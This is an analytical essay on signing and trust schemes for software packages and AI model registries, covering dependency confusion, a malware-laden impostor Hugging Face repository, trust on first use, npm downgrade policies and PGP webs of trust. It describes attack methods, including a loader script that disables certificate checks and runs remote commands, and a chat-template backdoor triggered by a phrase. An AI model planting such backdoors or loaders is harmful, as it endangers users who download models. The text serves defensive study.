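A Sigstore signature is the same whichever registry the file came from. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, argues that this leaves room for an attack called dependency confusion. A company might keep a private package called @acme/utils on its own registry. An attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on a public registry, and the company's download tool picks the attacker's package because its version number is higher. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that the attack worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

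McCann's solution is to put two signatures on every package. The publisher signs a manifest when packaging the files, which they can do offline. The registry then checks that signature against the public key it holds for the publisher, recomputes the digest of the contents, and confirms that the publisher is allowed to use the name. If these checks pass, the registry signs its own statement, which contains the manifest's digest, the package's name and version, the time of acceptance, and the results of the checks.

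The publisher's signature is evidence of who made the package, and the registry's is evidence of who accepted and distributed it. Users record the digest of the registry's public key in advance, along with the names the registry is responsible for, such as @acme. Their software then rejects any package under those names that lacks the registry's signature.

McCann describes a system that his own company built for packages used in AI workflows, not for model weights, but it would fit a model registry too. Suppose Ana's registry worked this way. Someone who stole her password but not her signing key could not publish as her, unless the password also let them register a new key. Someone who stole only the key could sign files but would not get the registry's signature. An attacker who controlled the registry could add its signature to any file, but would still need Ana's signature to deceive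 users who had got her public key somewhere else.

NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, comes closest among the eight software ecosystems McCann compares. It supports both author and repository signatures, but the repository signature is optional, and the installer doesn't check it by default.

McCann also offers a proof that the chance of a successful dependency confusion attack is zero. This is partly true by assumption, since he rules out theft of the registry's private key. The proof also has a gap, because his attacker is allowed to alter the user's configuration file, which normally contains the recorded digest of the registry's key. An attacker who replaced it with the digest of their own key, and pointed the software at their own registry, would not need the real key. McCann recommends storing the digests in a separate protected file, which would make this attack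 harder but not impossible.

His design has no way to revoke a stolen publisher key, and he says openly that it offers no protection against look-alike names.

### Whether a secure registry is enough

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues against the view that publishers don't need to sign if the registry is well protected. Supporters of that view argue that signing works only if a great many publishers sign and a great many users check, and that neither group has much incentive to do so. Because every file passes through the registry, they argue, a small team can protect all its users by requiring stronger logins, limiting access and keeping records of changes.

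They concede that a signature can be redundant when a user downloads directly from a well-secured registry, because the registry has already checked the publisher's identity and protected the file. Their main reply is that these controls "do not travel with artifacts".

Files often reach users indirectly. A company may download a model once and serve it to its staff from an internal cache. Volunteers run mirrors, which are copies of a registry on other servers, and Kalu and Davis list mirrors of Hugging Face among their examples. Military and other sensitive networks have no internet connection, so somebody carries files in on a disk. The final recipient cannot see the registry's login checks or access records, but can still check a signature, wherever the file came from, if they already have a trusted key or identity to check it against.

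Registries also have security failures. In 2013 attackers broke into RubyGems.org, the Ruby package registry, and its team had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. A bug found there in 2016 could have let someone replace certain packages. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, though the company found no sign of altered public models and reported that its container images and published packages were clean.

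The argument about travelling files is convincing, but it does not show that the publisher has to sign them. Kalu and Davis use "signing" broadly to include signatures on a registry's own records, as in the Linux distribution Debian. A registry signature of the kind McCann proposes would travel with the file just as well. Someone with an offline copy could use it to check which account had uploaded the files and when the registry had accepted them.

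A publisher's signature is more useful than the registry's when the registry is dishonest or compromised, because the registry cannot forge it. For someone who downloads one file directly from Hugging Face, this protection is most of the benefit of a publisher's signature. For a company that copies models between several networks, either signature is much better than none, and having both lets it check the author and the source separately.

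### The fake Privacy Filter repository

The repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026 is a good test of these schemes. The real model was at openai/privacy-filter and the copy was at Open-OSS/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). The copied page linked to OpenAI's real documentation, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

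Neither report mentions signatures. But suppose the impostor had signed everything properly, and Chen had checked the files without specifying whose signature he expected:

| Scheme | What the impostor needs | What Chen's verifier finds |
|---|---|---|
| Registry account | An account called Open-OSS | The files came from Open-OSS |
| Certificate authority | A certificate for any name the impostor controls | A valid signature under that name |
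| Keyless signing | An email account with an accepted login provider | A valid signature under that address, with a log entry |
| Publisher and registry both sign | A registered key and an upload that the registry accepts | Two valid signatures for Open-OSS |

All these results would be accurate. The impostor did control Open-OSS, and no scheme in the table checks whether Open-OSS is connected to OpenAI. A monitor run by OpenAI would not have detected the impostor's signature either, since it would search the log for OpenAI's identities and the signature would be under a different one.

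A signature might even have made the page more convincing. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in two patterns that looked computer-generated, so the attackers were willing to put effort into making the page look credible. If a registry shows a "verified" badge for every valid signature, an impostor can get one by signing with their own key. The badge needs to display the signer's identity prominently, and users need to read it.

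The script in the page's instructions for visitors had a function called `_verify_checksum_integrity`. It switched off a security check on internet connections, then fetched and ran a command from a public website, without verifying anything. The attackers could change that command at any time without editing the repository, so a signed manifest would still have matched the files after the malware changed.

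All four schemes would have caught the impostor if Chen had set his verifier to accept only OpenAI's account, name or login identity. He would have needed to get that identity from somewhere other than the page he was checking, such as OpenAI's own website, a list kept by his employer, or a record from an earlier download. If he had copied it from the fake page, his verifier would have accepted the impostor's signature.

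This is harder for converted models. HiddenLayer linked the same campaign to six repositories under an account called "anthfu", with names such as anthfu/Bonsai-8B-gguf and anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Several of the names suggested converted or modified copies of well-known models. Users don't expect the original developer to sign such copies, because people like Ben make most of them. Chen could insist on DeepSeek's signature for a model released by DeepSeek, but for a community conversion he first has to decide which of many strangers to trust.

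## Trust on first use and local key stores

Chen has no independent record of Ben's key, but his software can save the key that came with the first file from Ben's account and flag any later file that comes with a different one. This approach is called trust on first use. The software saves these records in a key store on Chen's own computer. Each entry, called a pin, ties a publisher's name to the expected key.

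For every signed download, the software does the following:

1. It checks the signature with the public key that came with the files, and rejects the files if the check fails.
2. It looks up the publisher's name in the key store.
3. If the store has no key for that name, it saves this one and accepts the files.
4. If the store has the same key, it accepts the files.
5. If the store has a different key, it stops and warns Chen.

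With keyless signing, the software has to pin the signer's login or workflow identity, because every signature uses a new key.

Even with these steps, an attacker who cannot sign as Ben could upload unsigned files. The software should therefore also warn Chen when a publisher who used to sign has stopped.

### SSH and the first connection

Many users of Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for logging in to another computer over a network, rely on trust on first use. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes two ways for a program to check a server's key. It can keep a local database of server names and keys, or rely on a certificate authority. The database needs no central organisation, but it can become a burden to maintain. As a shortcut, the program may accept a server's key unchecked on the first connection, save it, and compare the server's key with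 the saved copy on every later connection.

An unchecked first connection is safe from someone who only listens, but an attacker who intercepts it can answer in the server's place. The specification acknowledges this risk and advises against allowing unchecked connections by default. It still offers the option, on the grounds that a secure protocol does no good if people find it too awkward to use, and that the alternative at the time was older programs with much weaker protection.

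*Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) points out a second weakness. When a server's key changes, the user has to find out whether the change is genuine, and a user who accepts it without checking gets no protection. Red Hat's *Event Sequence of an SSH Connection* advises users to contact the server's administrator when the key changes. They must delete the saved key before they can connect again.

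Trust on first use suits SSH because people log in to the same few servers repeatedly, so they take one risky connection and are protected on all the later ones. Model users often behave differently. Someone who downloads a model once and never updates it gets no benefit from the pinned key, and someone who tries a different stranger's conversion every week takes the first-contact risk each time. Wendlandt and colleagues had the same concern about web browsing, where people visit many sites.

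### Chen's first and second downloads

Suppose Chen downloads Ben's model in March and an update in June. An attacker with their own key wants to give Chen a poisoned file under Ben's name.

| Who signed the March file | Who signed the June file | What Chen's software does in June |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ben | Accepts the update |
| Ben | The attacker | Warns that the key has changed |
| The attacker | The attacker | Accepts the update |
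| The attacker | Ben | Warns that the key has changed |

In the second row, the pin lets Chen's software detect the new key even if the attacker has broken into the registry or stolen Ben's password.

In the third row, the attacker was already present in March, so Chen's software saved the attacker's key under Ben's name and now treats every poisoned update as genuine. McCann's package registry, which uses pins to catch stolen accounts, has the same problem at first contact.

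The fourth row is worse in one way, because Chen's software warns him against the real model, which Ben has restored after recovering his account. The warning is identical to the one in the second row because the software detects only that the two keys differ, so Chen may reasonably decide to keep the poisoned version.

Software that trusts keys on first use always treats a look-alike repository as a first contact, because the publisher name is different. Even if Chen had pinned OpenAI's key before finding the fake Privacy Filter page, his software would have found no entry for "Open-OSS" and saved the impostor's key. A notice that he had never downloaded anything from this publisher would help, because that might seem odd to someone who regularly uses OpenAI's models.

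Pinning a key can't protect Chen from the publisher either, because a publisher can sign both a clean version and a poisoned one with the same key. The GGUF attackers of November 2026 could have done this.

### Key stores filled by hand

Chen could instead fill the key store himself with keys from sources other than the registry, and set his software to reject any other key. This avoids the risk of trusting an unverified key on first contact, but he has to find and check a key for every publisher he wants to use.

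Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, built a system like this for add-on robot software. Each robot installation has a folder of public keys, and its operator adds or removes a publisher by copying in or deleting a key file. They chose this design because some sites have no internet connection and because a hospital and a warehouse may want to accept different publishers.

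Their acceptance rule has two conditions. If m is the package, σ its signature, pk the public key that comes with it and T the set of keys in the folder, the system accepts the package when:

Verify(pk, SHA256(m), σ) = yes, and pk ∈ T

This rule applies in strict mode. By default, the system warns about packages that are unsigned or have an unknown signer, but still installs them. It always refuses a package that does not match its signature.

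Qin and colleagues tested strict mode with 5,000 simulated attacks, 1,000 of each kind:

| Attack | Refused | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown publisher signs a malicious package | 1,000 | The key is not in T |
| Somebody alters a package after signing | 1,000 | The signature does not match |
| Somebody forges a trusted publisher's signature | 1,000 | The signature is invalid |
| A publisher keeps signing after the operator has removed their key | 1,000 | The key is no longer in T |
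| Somebody offers an old, vulnerable version with its genuine signature | 966 | The version is below a set minimum |

The first and fourth results follow by definition, because the rule accepts only keys in T and so would refuse an unknown key in every trial. The second and third depend on the strength of the hash function and signature scheme, which a test that takes under five seconds on a laptop cannot measure. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all four results hold by construction. The trials can help find bugs in the program, but they don't show how well a robot fleet would survive real attacks.

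Only the 96.6% refusal rate for old versions was measured. An old release satisfies both conditions of the rule, so the operator has to set a minimum version to catch it, a feature that is off by default. Without a minimum version, the system refused none of the old versions. With one, 34 still got through because their version numbers had unusual spacing or pre-release labels, which the program compared wrongly. A real attacker would look for an old release with such a label, so the 3.4% failure rate is not a good estimate of the attacker's chances.

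As written, the rule also doesn't tie a key to particular packages. A company that the operator trusts for gripper software could sign a "new version" of another company's navigation software, and the package would meet both conditions. Chen's software avoids this by looking up the publisher's name first. A hand-filled store for models should do the same.

A small mistake in checking signing keys can defeat revocation. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a system that installs signed document packs for a language model on a Raspberry Pi. The first version accepted a signature from any key in its store, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. An attacker with a revoked key could therefore sign a manifest that named the current key, and the system would accept it. The developers found the flaw during review and made both checks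 use the same key.

The difficulty with filling a key store by hand is the human work, especially when a key is stolen and somebody has to delete it from every installation. The keys need little storage: in Qin and colleagues' system a key takes 113 bytes, so 1,000 publishers need about 113 KB. They consider filling the store by hand adequate for a household robot but not for a warehouse with 1,000 robots. A reasonable compromise for someone like Chen is to check the keys of the few publishers he depends on most and use trust on first use for the rest.

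### The no-downgrade policy on npm

Software packages offer a way to see how often a rule based on past releases would raise an alarm. In November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages from the npm registry, added an optional setting called no-downgrade. It compares the kind of evidence behind each release, which it ranks in this order:

1. The project's own build workflow uploaded the release, under an identity registered with npm (a "trusted publisher").
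2. The release has provenance, a signed record of the workflow that produced it.
3. The release has neither.

The policy blocks any release that ranks below an earlier one of the same package. It is meant to stop an attacker who steals a maintainer's password or access token and uploads a malicious version by hand, without the evidence that the project's workflow normally leaves.

This is a form of trust on first use, because earlier releases set the standard for later ones. pnpm reads the history from the registry, so a new user benefits from it immediately, but must rely on the registry to report it accurately.

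In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tried to install the latest versions of 1,997 packages with the policy switched on. The policy blocked 1.6% of installs among the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% among 997 recently updated ones. The 1.6% figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0% to 4.5%, because a single release caused 14 of the 16 blocked installs.

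To see which attacks the policy could catch, Santos-Grueiro examined 1,654 npm packages that had received malicious releases since 2023. Only 17.5% had an earlier release with provenance or a trusted publisher. For the rest, the policy had no earlier evidence to compare with the malicious release. The 17.5% figure is uncertain because two attack campaigns account for about half of the packages with earlier evidence.

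He then reconstructed 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The policy flagged 17 of them, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence. Thirteen would have passed with provenance from a repository that the attacker controlled, because the policy checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names. For the other two, the attacker had taken over the maintainer's account and could have registered a new trusted publisher.

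So the 17 detections depend partly on attackers leaving out evidence that they had little reason to add before anyone checked for it. If many users turn the policy on, future attackers will probably add it.

Pins on the signer's identity are stricter, because they compare who signed. Santos-Grueiro tested them on 165 npm and PyPI packages that each had at least two releases with keyless signatures. A pin on the full identity raised an alert on 75.8% of the packages. The same pins raised no alerts on the 41 malicious releases, because none of those releases had a keyless signature and the pins ignored unsigned ones.

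### Backports and branch names

A security fix caused most of the failures among popular packages. In June 2023 the developers of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, fixed a vulnerability in version 7.5.2 and published it with provenance. Many projects still used version 6, so in July a maintainer copied the fix to that line (a backport) and published it by hand as 6.3.1. Because 6.3.1 came out after 7.5.2 and had no provenance, pnpm rejects it as a "possible package takeover".

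Comparing each release only with earlier ones in its own release line would prevent up to 59 of the 92 failed installs in the two groups. But it would let through three of the 17 malicious releases that the policy flagged, including one from the axios attack of March 2026. Attackers can publish to an old line as easily as maintainers can. Santos-Grueiro found no version of the rule that could distinguish a recent backport from an attack, since both can look like a release uploaded by hand from the usual account.

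A release may be legitimate even when the evidence is missing. In April 2026 the uuid package's developers backported one fix to three older release lines, two through the trusted publisher and one by hand. pnpm's policy blocked only the one published by hand. Five days later they published that fix again through the trusted publisher, and pnpm accepted it.

The alerts on signing identities mostly have a more mundane cause. When a build workflow signs a release, its identity includes the Git branch or tag it ran from. A branch is a separate line of development, and a tag is a label for one particular version. If Ana's workflow signed her adapter from a tag for each release, her first two identities might be:

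```
ana/adapter/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/tags/v1.0
ana/adapter/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/tags/v1.1
```

If a pin compares the whole line, Ana appears as a new signer with each release, even though the repository and workflow are the same.

Models signed by the same kind of workflow would have this problem, but those of a publisher who signs under an email address would not. Backports are probably rarer for models than for software libraries, but publishers make similar changes by hand. Ana might release her weights through a workflow and later correct the chat template from her laptop, under her own login. Her users' software would then receive less evidence for the correction than for the original release, as with semver.

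The figures of 1.6%, 7.6% and 17.5% describe npm, so they can't be used as estimates for a model registry. But the condition behind the 17.5% figure also applies to model registries, which is that a rule that compares releases can only help if the publisher signed earlier ones.

### How many alarms are real

A rule that rarely flags harmless releases can still give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one release in 100,000 is an attack and that every attack changes the signer's key. Suppose also that 1% of harmless releases change it, because publishers replace old laptops or move to a new workflow.

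Among 100,000 releases there would be one attack and about 1,000 harmless changes. Chen's software would raise about 1,001 alarms, of which one would be real, or about 0.1%. In general, if p is the share of releases that are attacks, s is the share of attacks that raise an alarm and f is the share of harmless releases that do:

P(attack | alarm) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

With p = 0.00001, s = 1 and f = 0.01, this gives 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.0099999), again about 0.001. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 1%. Harmless changes would have to be as rare as attacks for half of the alarms to be real.

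A false-alarm rate of 1% is plausible. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of ordinary npm packages, pnpm's rule blocked 83 of 18,225 stable releases (about 0.5%), although 66 of the 83 came from one package.

Someone who updates 100 components a month would see about one false alarm a month, and a real one about every 83 years on average. They would soon learn to dismiss the warning. Yet a warning raises the chance of an attack from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. That may justify spending a few minutes looking for an announcement from the publisher, but most people won't accept a program that refuses to install the update.

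Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched on the npm policy, and 37.1% of them exempted some releases. Most of those exempted exact versions, which is fairly safe if somebody has reviewed them. But 290 repositories exempted whole packages, so the policy would not check later releases of those packages, including malicious ones.

### Remedies and their costs

Wendlandt and colleagues proposed a group of servers, called notaries, that regularly record the keys they observe from different places on the internet. When a user's software encounters an unknown or changed key, it checks the records of several notaries. It accepts the key if at least q of the n notaries have observed it consistently for a set period. One of their examples requires three-quarters of the notaries and at least one day.

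For models, such notaries could record the key each popular account uses. If an attacker sent a false key only to Chen, the notaries would report a different one. With eight notaries and a threshold of six, the attacker would need to control six to get the false key accepted. But an attacker who disabled three could stop Chen from accepting any new key, including a genuine one.

If the attacker controls the registry, every notary receives the false key, and only the waiting period protects Chen. The fake Privacy Filter account would also have passed once its key was old enough, because every observer would have seen the same key for Open-OSS. Honest newcomers and publishers who have just changed keys also have to wait. The notaries also learn which publishers Chen is interested in.

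When Santos-Grueiro compared signing identities without the branch or tag, the share of packages with alerts fell from 75.8% to 13.9%. Comparing only the repository that ran the workflow lowered it to 7.9%. These changes take little work, but they weaken the check, because an attacker who could run the signing workflow from an unreviewed branch would match the publisher's pinned identity. Santos-Grueiro recommends pinning the repository and workflow file and accepting any tag. Projects that sign from separate maintenance branches can keep the branch names in the pin.

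A program for running models could come with the keys or identities of well-known publishers already pinned in its key store, and a company could do the same for its staff. A user's first download from one of those publishers would then be as safe as the second, provided the program itself came from a trustworthy source.

Somebody has to keep the list up to date, though, because an outdated pin makes the program reject genuine releases. Web browsers had a related problem with a system that let websites specify which keys to expect. Santos-Grueiro notes that this system could lock users out of a site after a key change, and that Chrome eventually dropped it. A list of well-known publishers is also unlikely to include Ben or the many other people who make converted copies.

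Several package managers added waiting periods before installing new releases in 2025 and 2026, to give others time to discover malicious ones, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, more than twice as many as the no-downgrade policy flagged. The policy flagged the other five, so the two together would have stopped all 41, as long as the attackers added no evidence.

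A one-day wait before downloading may be too short for models. The poisoned GGUF files of November 2026 stayed online for about three days, so a user who waited one day could still have downloaded one, but a one-week wait would have prevented this. The software must also count the wait from the latest change to the files, because the attackers changed templates in existing repositories.

Waiting also delays security fixes, and *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* cites earlier evidence linking outdated packages to security risk. Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in time. Security software may detect a password-stealing script within hours, but a chat template like Fogel and colleagues', which causes false answers only after a trigger phrase, could go unnoticed for months.

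## Webs of trust among contributors

Chen could also rely on people he already trusts to tell him which strangers' keys are genuine. In a web of trust, participants sign statements about one another's keys, and a verifier follows those statements from keys he has checked himself to keys he has not. Phil Zimmermann proposed the idea in 1992 in the manual for PGP, his encryption and signing program. GnuPG (GPG) still supports it.

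### Valid keys and trusted introducers

A web of trust is a graph. Each node is a key, and an arrow from Ben's key to Ana's means that Ben has signed a statement that the second key belongs to Ana. The statement helps Chen only if he believes both that Ben's key is genuine and that Ben checks keys carefully before signing them. Chen might hold the first belief without the second, since he can be certain that he has a developer's real key and still suspect that the developer signs friends' keys without checking them.

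The GnuPG manual calls a key "valid" if the user believes it belongs to the person it names, and uses "trust" for the user's confidence in the owner's judgement when signing other keys. The program calculates validity, but the user has to enter trust in each person by hand, as unknown, none, marginal or full. An introducer is someone whose signatures on other keys count for the user.

Under GnuPG's classic rule, Chen's software accepts a key when both of these conditions hold:

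- Chen signed the key himself, or one fully trusted introducer signed it, or three marginally trusted introducers did. The introducers' own keys must be valid too.
- The path of signatures from Chen's key to this one is no more than five steps long.

Suppose six contributors have signed one another's keys like this:

```
        +--> Ben --------------+
        |                      v
Chen ---+--> Dev ------------> Ana
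        |                      ^
        +--> Ema ---> Finn ----+
```

Chen trusts Ema fully and trusts Ben, Dev and Finn marginally. To decide whether Ana's key is valid, his software works outwards from his own key:

1. Chen signed the keys of Ben, Dev and Ema, so all three are valid.
2. Ema signed Finn's key. Her key is valid and Chen trusts her fully, so Finn's key is valid.
3. Ben, Dev and Finn signed Ana's key. They have valid keys and marginal trust, and there are three of them, so Ana's key is valid. The longest path has three steps.

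Suppose Ema's signature on Finn's key expires, which removes one arrow. Finn's key is no longer valid, so his signature on Ana's key stops counting, although it is still there and Chen still trusts his judgement. With only two marginal introducers left, the software no longer accepts Ana's key, even though nothing about Ana has changed. The same would happen if Ema had to revoke her own key.

Users can change the numbers in the rule. The GnuPG manual notes that requiring several short paths gives a strong guarantee, but Chen then has to check and sign more keys in person.

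### One attacker with a thousand keys

Making a key costs nothing. An attacker can generate a thousand keys under invented names and make them all sign one another, which gives a group that looks better connected than most real communities. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The signatures inside the group are useless until an honest person signs one of the keys, so suppose the attacker meets Finn at a conference, shows him a convincing passport and gets him to sign a key for "Gus". Gus's key then signs the other 999, and all thousand sign a false key in Ana's name:

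```
Chen ---> Ema ---> Finn ---> Gus ---> 999 fakes ---> false "Ana"
```

(Gus also signs the false key directly.)

GnuPG's classic rule copes well with this. Chen trusts Finn only marginally, so Gus's key isn't valid, and even if it were, Chen would have to rate Gus as an introducer by hand. But this protection depends on Chen's own ratings, and he can't rate every stranger on a registry. To handle strangers automatically, his software would have to work out trust from the shape of the graph, using a rule called a trust metric.

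The simplest metric accepts everyone whom the verifier can reach by following arrows. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, points out that this is also the weakest, because one mistaken signature lets in as many fakes as the attacker cares to make. Other metrics compare the real and false keys as follows:

| What the software measures | Real key for Ana | False key for Ana |
|---|---|---|
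| Length of the shortest path | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| Number of different paths | 3 | At least 1,000 |
| Number of independent paths | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum flow | 120 | 40 |

Counting all paths gives the worst result, because each new fake key adds another path. Independent paths share no keys except the first and last. Every path to the false key runs through both Ema and Finn, so there is only one independent path to it. If Chen's software requires three independent paths, the attacker has to find a way in on three separate routes. Fooling both Ema and Finn would provide only one, since they are on the same route.

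A flow metric treats trust as a quantity that people can divide but not increase. Suppose Chen gives 40 units each to Ben, Dev and Ema, and his software accepts a key that receives at least 120. The real key receives 40 along each of the three routes, which is enough. The thousand fakes share only the 40 units that reach Finn, however many signatures they exchange. Without Ema's signature on Finn's key, the real key would receive only 80 and be rejected, as it was under GnuPG's rule.

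Sequoia, a newer program for the same kind of keys, uses this sort of calculation. According to ArchWiki, it accepts a key when the maximum flow from the user's own starting key is at least 120, and a single path carries only as much as its weakest link. Overlapping paths are the difficult part because they can take capacity from each other, according to the Docs.rs documentation for *berblom*, another flow program.

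*WoT*, a bug report for the widely used GnuPG software, describes a case in which adding a marginal trust signature made another key less valid. In the developers' discussion, *GnuPG Web-of-Trust calculations based on trust-signatures don't add up*, Gillmor (2025) accepted that extra signatures need not always raise a key's validity, but did not expect them to lower it.

### How many people an attacker has to fool

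*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) proves a limit on every metric of this kind. Suppose an attacker steals the private keys of Ben, Dev and Finn, the three people who signed Ana's key. The attacker uses all three to sign a false key for Ana and stops the real signatures from reaching Chen. The graph has the same shape as before, with the false key in place of the real one, so any calculation based only on the shape gives the same result for both keys.

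In general, if d people have signed a key, an attacker who steals all d of their keys can replace the signed key. Levien and Aiken designed a flow metric that resists almost every attack on fewer than d keys.

Tricking people is less powerful than stealing their keys. In their model, a tricked person vouches for a bad introducer but does not sign the false key itself, so the attacker has to work one step further back, on the people who vouch for Ana's signers. There may be up to d² of them, or αd² if some vouch for several signers, where α is usually between 0.5 and 1. With d = 10 and α = 0.5, the results are:

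| Metric | Stolen keys needed | People to trick |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 1 | 1 |
| Independent paths | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum flow, tuned against tricks | 10 | 50 |

The figure of 50 is probably optimistic for a community like Chen's, because the model does not account for someone with a forged passport asking Ana's friends directly to sign a false key in her name.

All these numbers also hold only if every key has ten signers. In the 1996 PGP data that Levien and Aiken cite, about 35% of keys in the well-connected part of the graph had only one. Whatever the trust metric, a user must either reject all of those keys' owners or accept that a single stolen key would be enough to impersonate any of them.

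### Advogato's flow metric

Levien also ran a flow metric on a real website. Advogato, a message board for free software developers, opened in November 1999 and let members certify one another. Its metric started from a few trusted accounts, called the seed, and calculated the whole set of community members at once instead of evaluating each person separately.

Every account had a capacity, which was smaller the further it was from the seed. An accepted account used up one unit and could pass on the rest. A tricked member with capacity c could therefore let in at most c − 1 fakes. For a set C of tricked members, where member x has capacity cₓ:

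fakes accepted ≤ Σ (cₓ − 1), summed over every x in C

In the example of the six contributors, Chen is the seed and has a capacity of 12. Accounts one step away from him have a capacity of 4, those two steps away have 2, and those three steps away have 1. The metric accepts all six honest people. Finn is two steps away, so he uses one unit and has one left for Gus, who is fake. The other 999 fakes get nothing. If the attacker had fooled Ema instead, the metric could have accepted up to three fakes.

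Levien reported that the site had over 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or abuse, which he considered strong anecdotal evidence for the metric. However, a small board for programmers may not have attracted many determined attackers.

Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, found a gap in the security proof. The proof uses capacities as they are after the attack, and the attacker can raise them by moving tricked accounts closer to the seed. In his example, an attacker tricks one member with capacity 400 and 400 members with capacity 1, and the formula seems to allow 399 fakes. But the attacker can get the member with capacity 400 to certify a fake account, which then certifies the other 400 members. This moves them much closer to the seed and raises their capacity to 25 each, so the formula allows 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999 fakes.

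The proof no longer rules out the attacker getting that many, but whether this would happen depends on how much flow reaches those 400 members by other routes. Ruderman preferred PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, because it limits the attacker's score to a fixed multiple of the score that the tricked pages had before the attack.

Members also certified people without checking who they were. Somebody registered as "rms", the initials of the free software campaigner Richard Stallman. Ruderman counted 288 members who had certified this fake account at the highest level, and the metric gave it the top rating. One of those members was fairly sure that the account was not Stallman's but certified it anyway as a tribute to him.

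Limiting the number of fakes works well for a message board, where one troll among a thousand members does little harm, but it is less useful for signing keys, because the one fake that gets through might be the false key for Ana. Levien also proposed a directory that would use this metric to match names to keys, though he thought an attacker could probably take over a single name with little effort.

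Flow metrics might be more useful to registries for counting things such as likes. Nearly all the likes on the fake Privacy Filter page came from accounts whose names looked computer-generated. If Hugging Face had counted only likes from accounts that passed a flow metric, the attacker would have needed genuine users to vouch for many of those accounts.

### Key-signing parties and the keyserver flood

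PGP users built their web of trust partly at key-signing parties. They met in person, compared fingerprints (digests of their public keys), looked at each other's identity documents and signed each other's keys afterwards. They usually published the signatures on keyservers, which are public directories of keys. By early 2018, the largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other contained about 62,000 keys.

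Linux developers turned to the same method after a break-in at kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux kernel. In *kernel.org status*, Anvin (2011) asked developers to create keys and get other developers to sign them before he restored their access. Jon Masters, quoted by Halasa (2011) in *kernel.org status*, had stopped going to key-signing parties because he found them "mostly a show". Few people can recognise a forged foreign passport, and having met someone once is little evidence of how carefully they will check other people's keys.

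In June 2019, unknown attackers added junk signatures, up to about 150,000 per key, to the keys of two well-known OpenPGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. When users downloaded these keys, GnuPG could become too slow to use. The attack worked because anybody could attach a signature to anybody else's key, and the main network of keyservers never deleted anything, a design meant to make censorship difficult.

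The GnuPG developers responded by making the program, by default, ignore other people's signatures on keys from keyservers. This protected users from the flood of signatures, but it also cut off the main way they had received the signatures that make up the web of trust.

A newer server, keys.openpgp.org, checks that the owner controls the email address on a key before listing it under that address. Barker (2023) writes in *Thoughts on PyPI, PGP and Sigstore* that the server has made keys easier to find and unknown keys easier to judge. In effect, though, users trust the server to connect a key with an address, much as they would trust a certificate authority.

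### Why PyPI dropped PGP signatures

PyPI let publishers upload a PGP signature with each package until May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports an audit of the previous three years, in which 1,069 keys had made about 50,000 signatures. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public keyservers. Auditors could not meaningfully verify nearly half of the rest, because the keys had expired or lacked a valid link to an identity, so users could check only 36% of all the keys.

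Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time. Stufft, a PyPI administrator, concluded that this didn't justify the work of supporting signatures in every new feature that involved file storage.

The 36% figure is also too high as a measure of the web of trust. It counts keys that were current and named an owner, but a stranger could have put any name on a key. The audit did not check whether a typical user had a path of signatures to any of those keys.

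Python developers raised several objections in the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*. One argued that publishers had avoided the feature partly because PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that they would remove it. OpenStack, a large cloud software project, had already moved its signatures to a separate site for that reason. According to another reply, 4% of uploads were signed in 2016. The administrators' hints could explain the later fall to 0.3%, but a simpler explanation is that few people found the signatures useful.

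Another developer thought the overall share was irrelevant. If a user has personally verified a few publishers' keys, signatures on those publishers' packages protect that user even when nobody else signs. This is a fair point, but it supports a key store filled by hand rather than a web of trust. Debian's uscan worked this way, with packagers manually entering each expected key. It was the only tool Stufft knew of in 2016 that checked PyPI's signatures.

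PyPI has since adopted Sigstore, which, as LWN observes, replaces the web of trust with central authorities.

### Webs that developers use today

The web of trust survives mainly in smaller communities where members have a reason to maintain it. Arch Linux, an operating system, uses a few main signing keys as the starting points for checking its packagers. Sequoia-PGP's *Pretty graphics for the Web of Trust* (2023) traced one packager's key from five of these main keys. Three paths led to it, each worth 120 units of trust, for a total of 360, three times what Sequoia requires. An attacker who stole one main key could not have reached that total. The holders of the main keys are in effect a small committee whose members check one another, and the system works because Arch Linux comes with their keys.

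The Linux kernel developers still use the web of trust they started in 2011. A newcomer needs signatures from two other kernel developers, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*. Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation manually maintains the collection of keys. Without his review, two fake members could admit any number of others by signing their keys.

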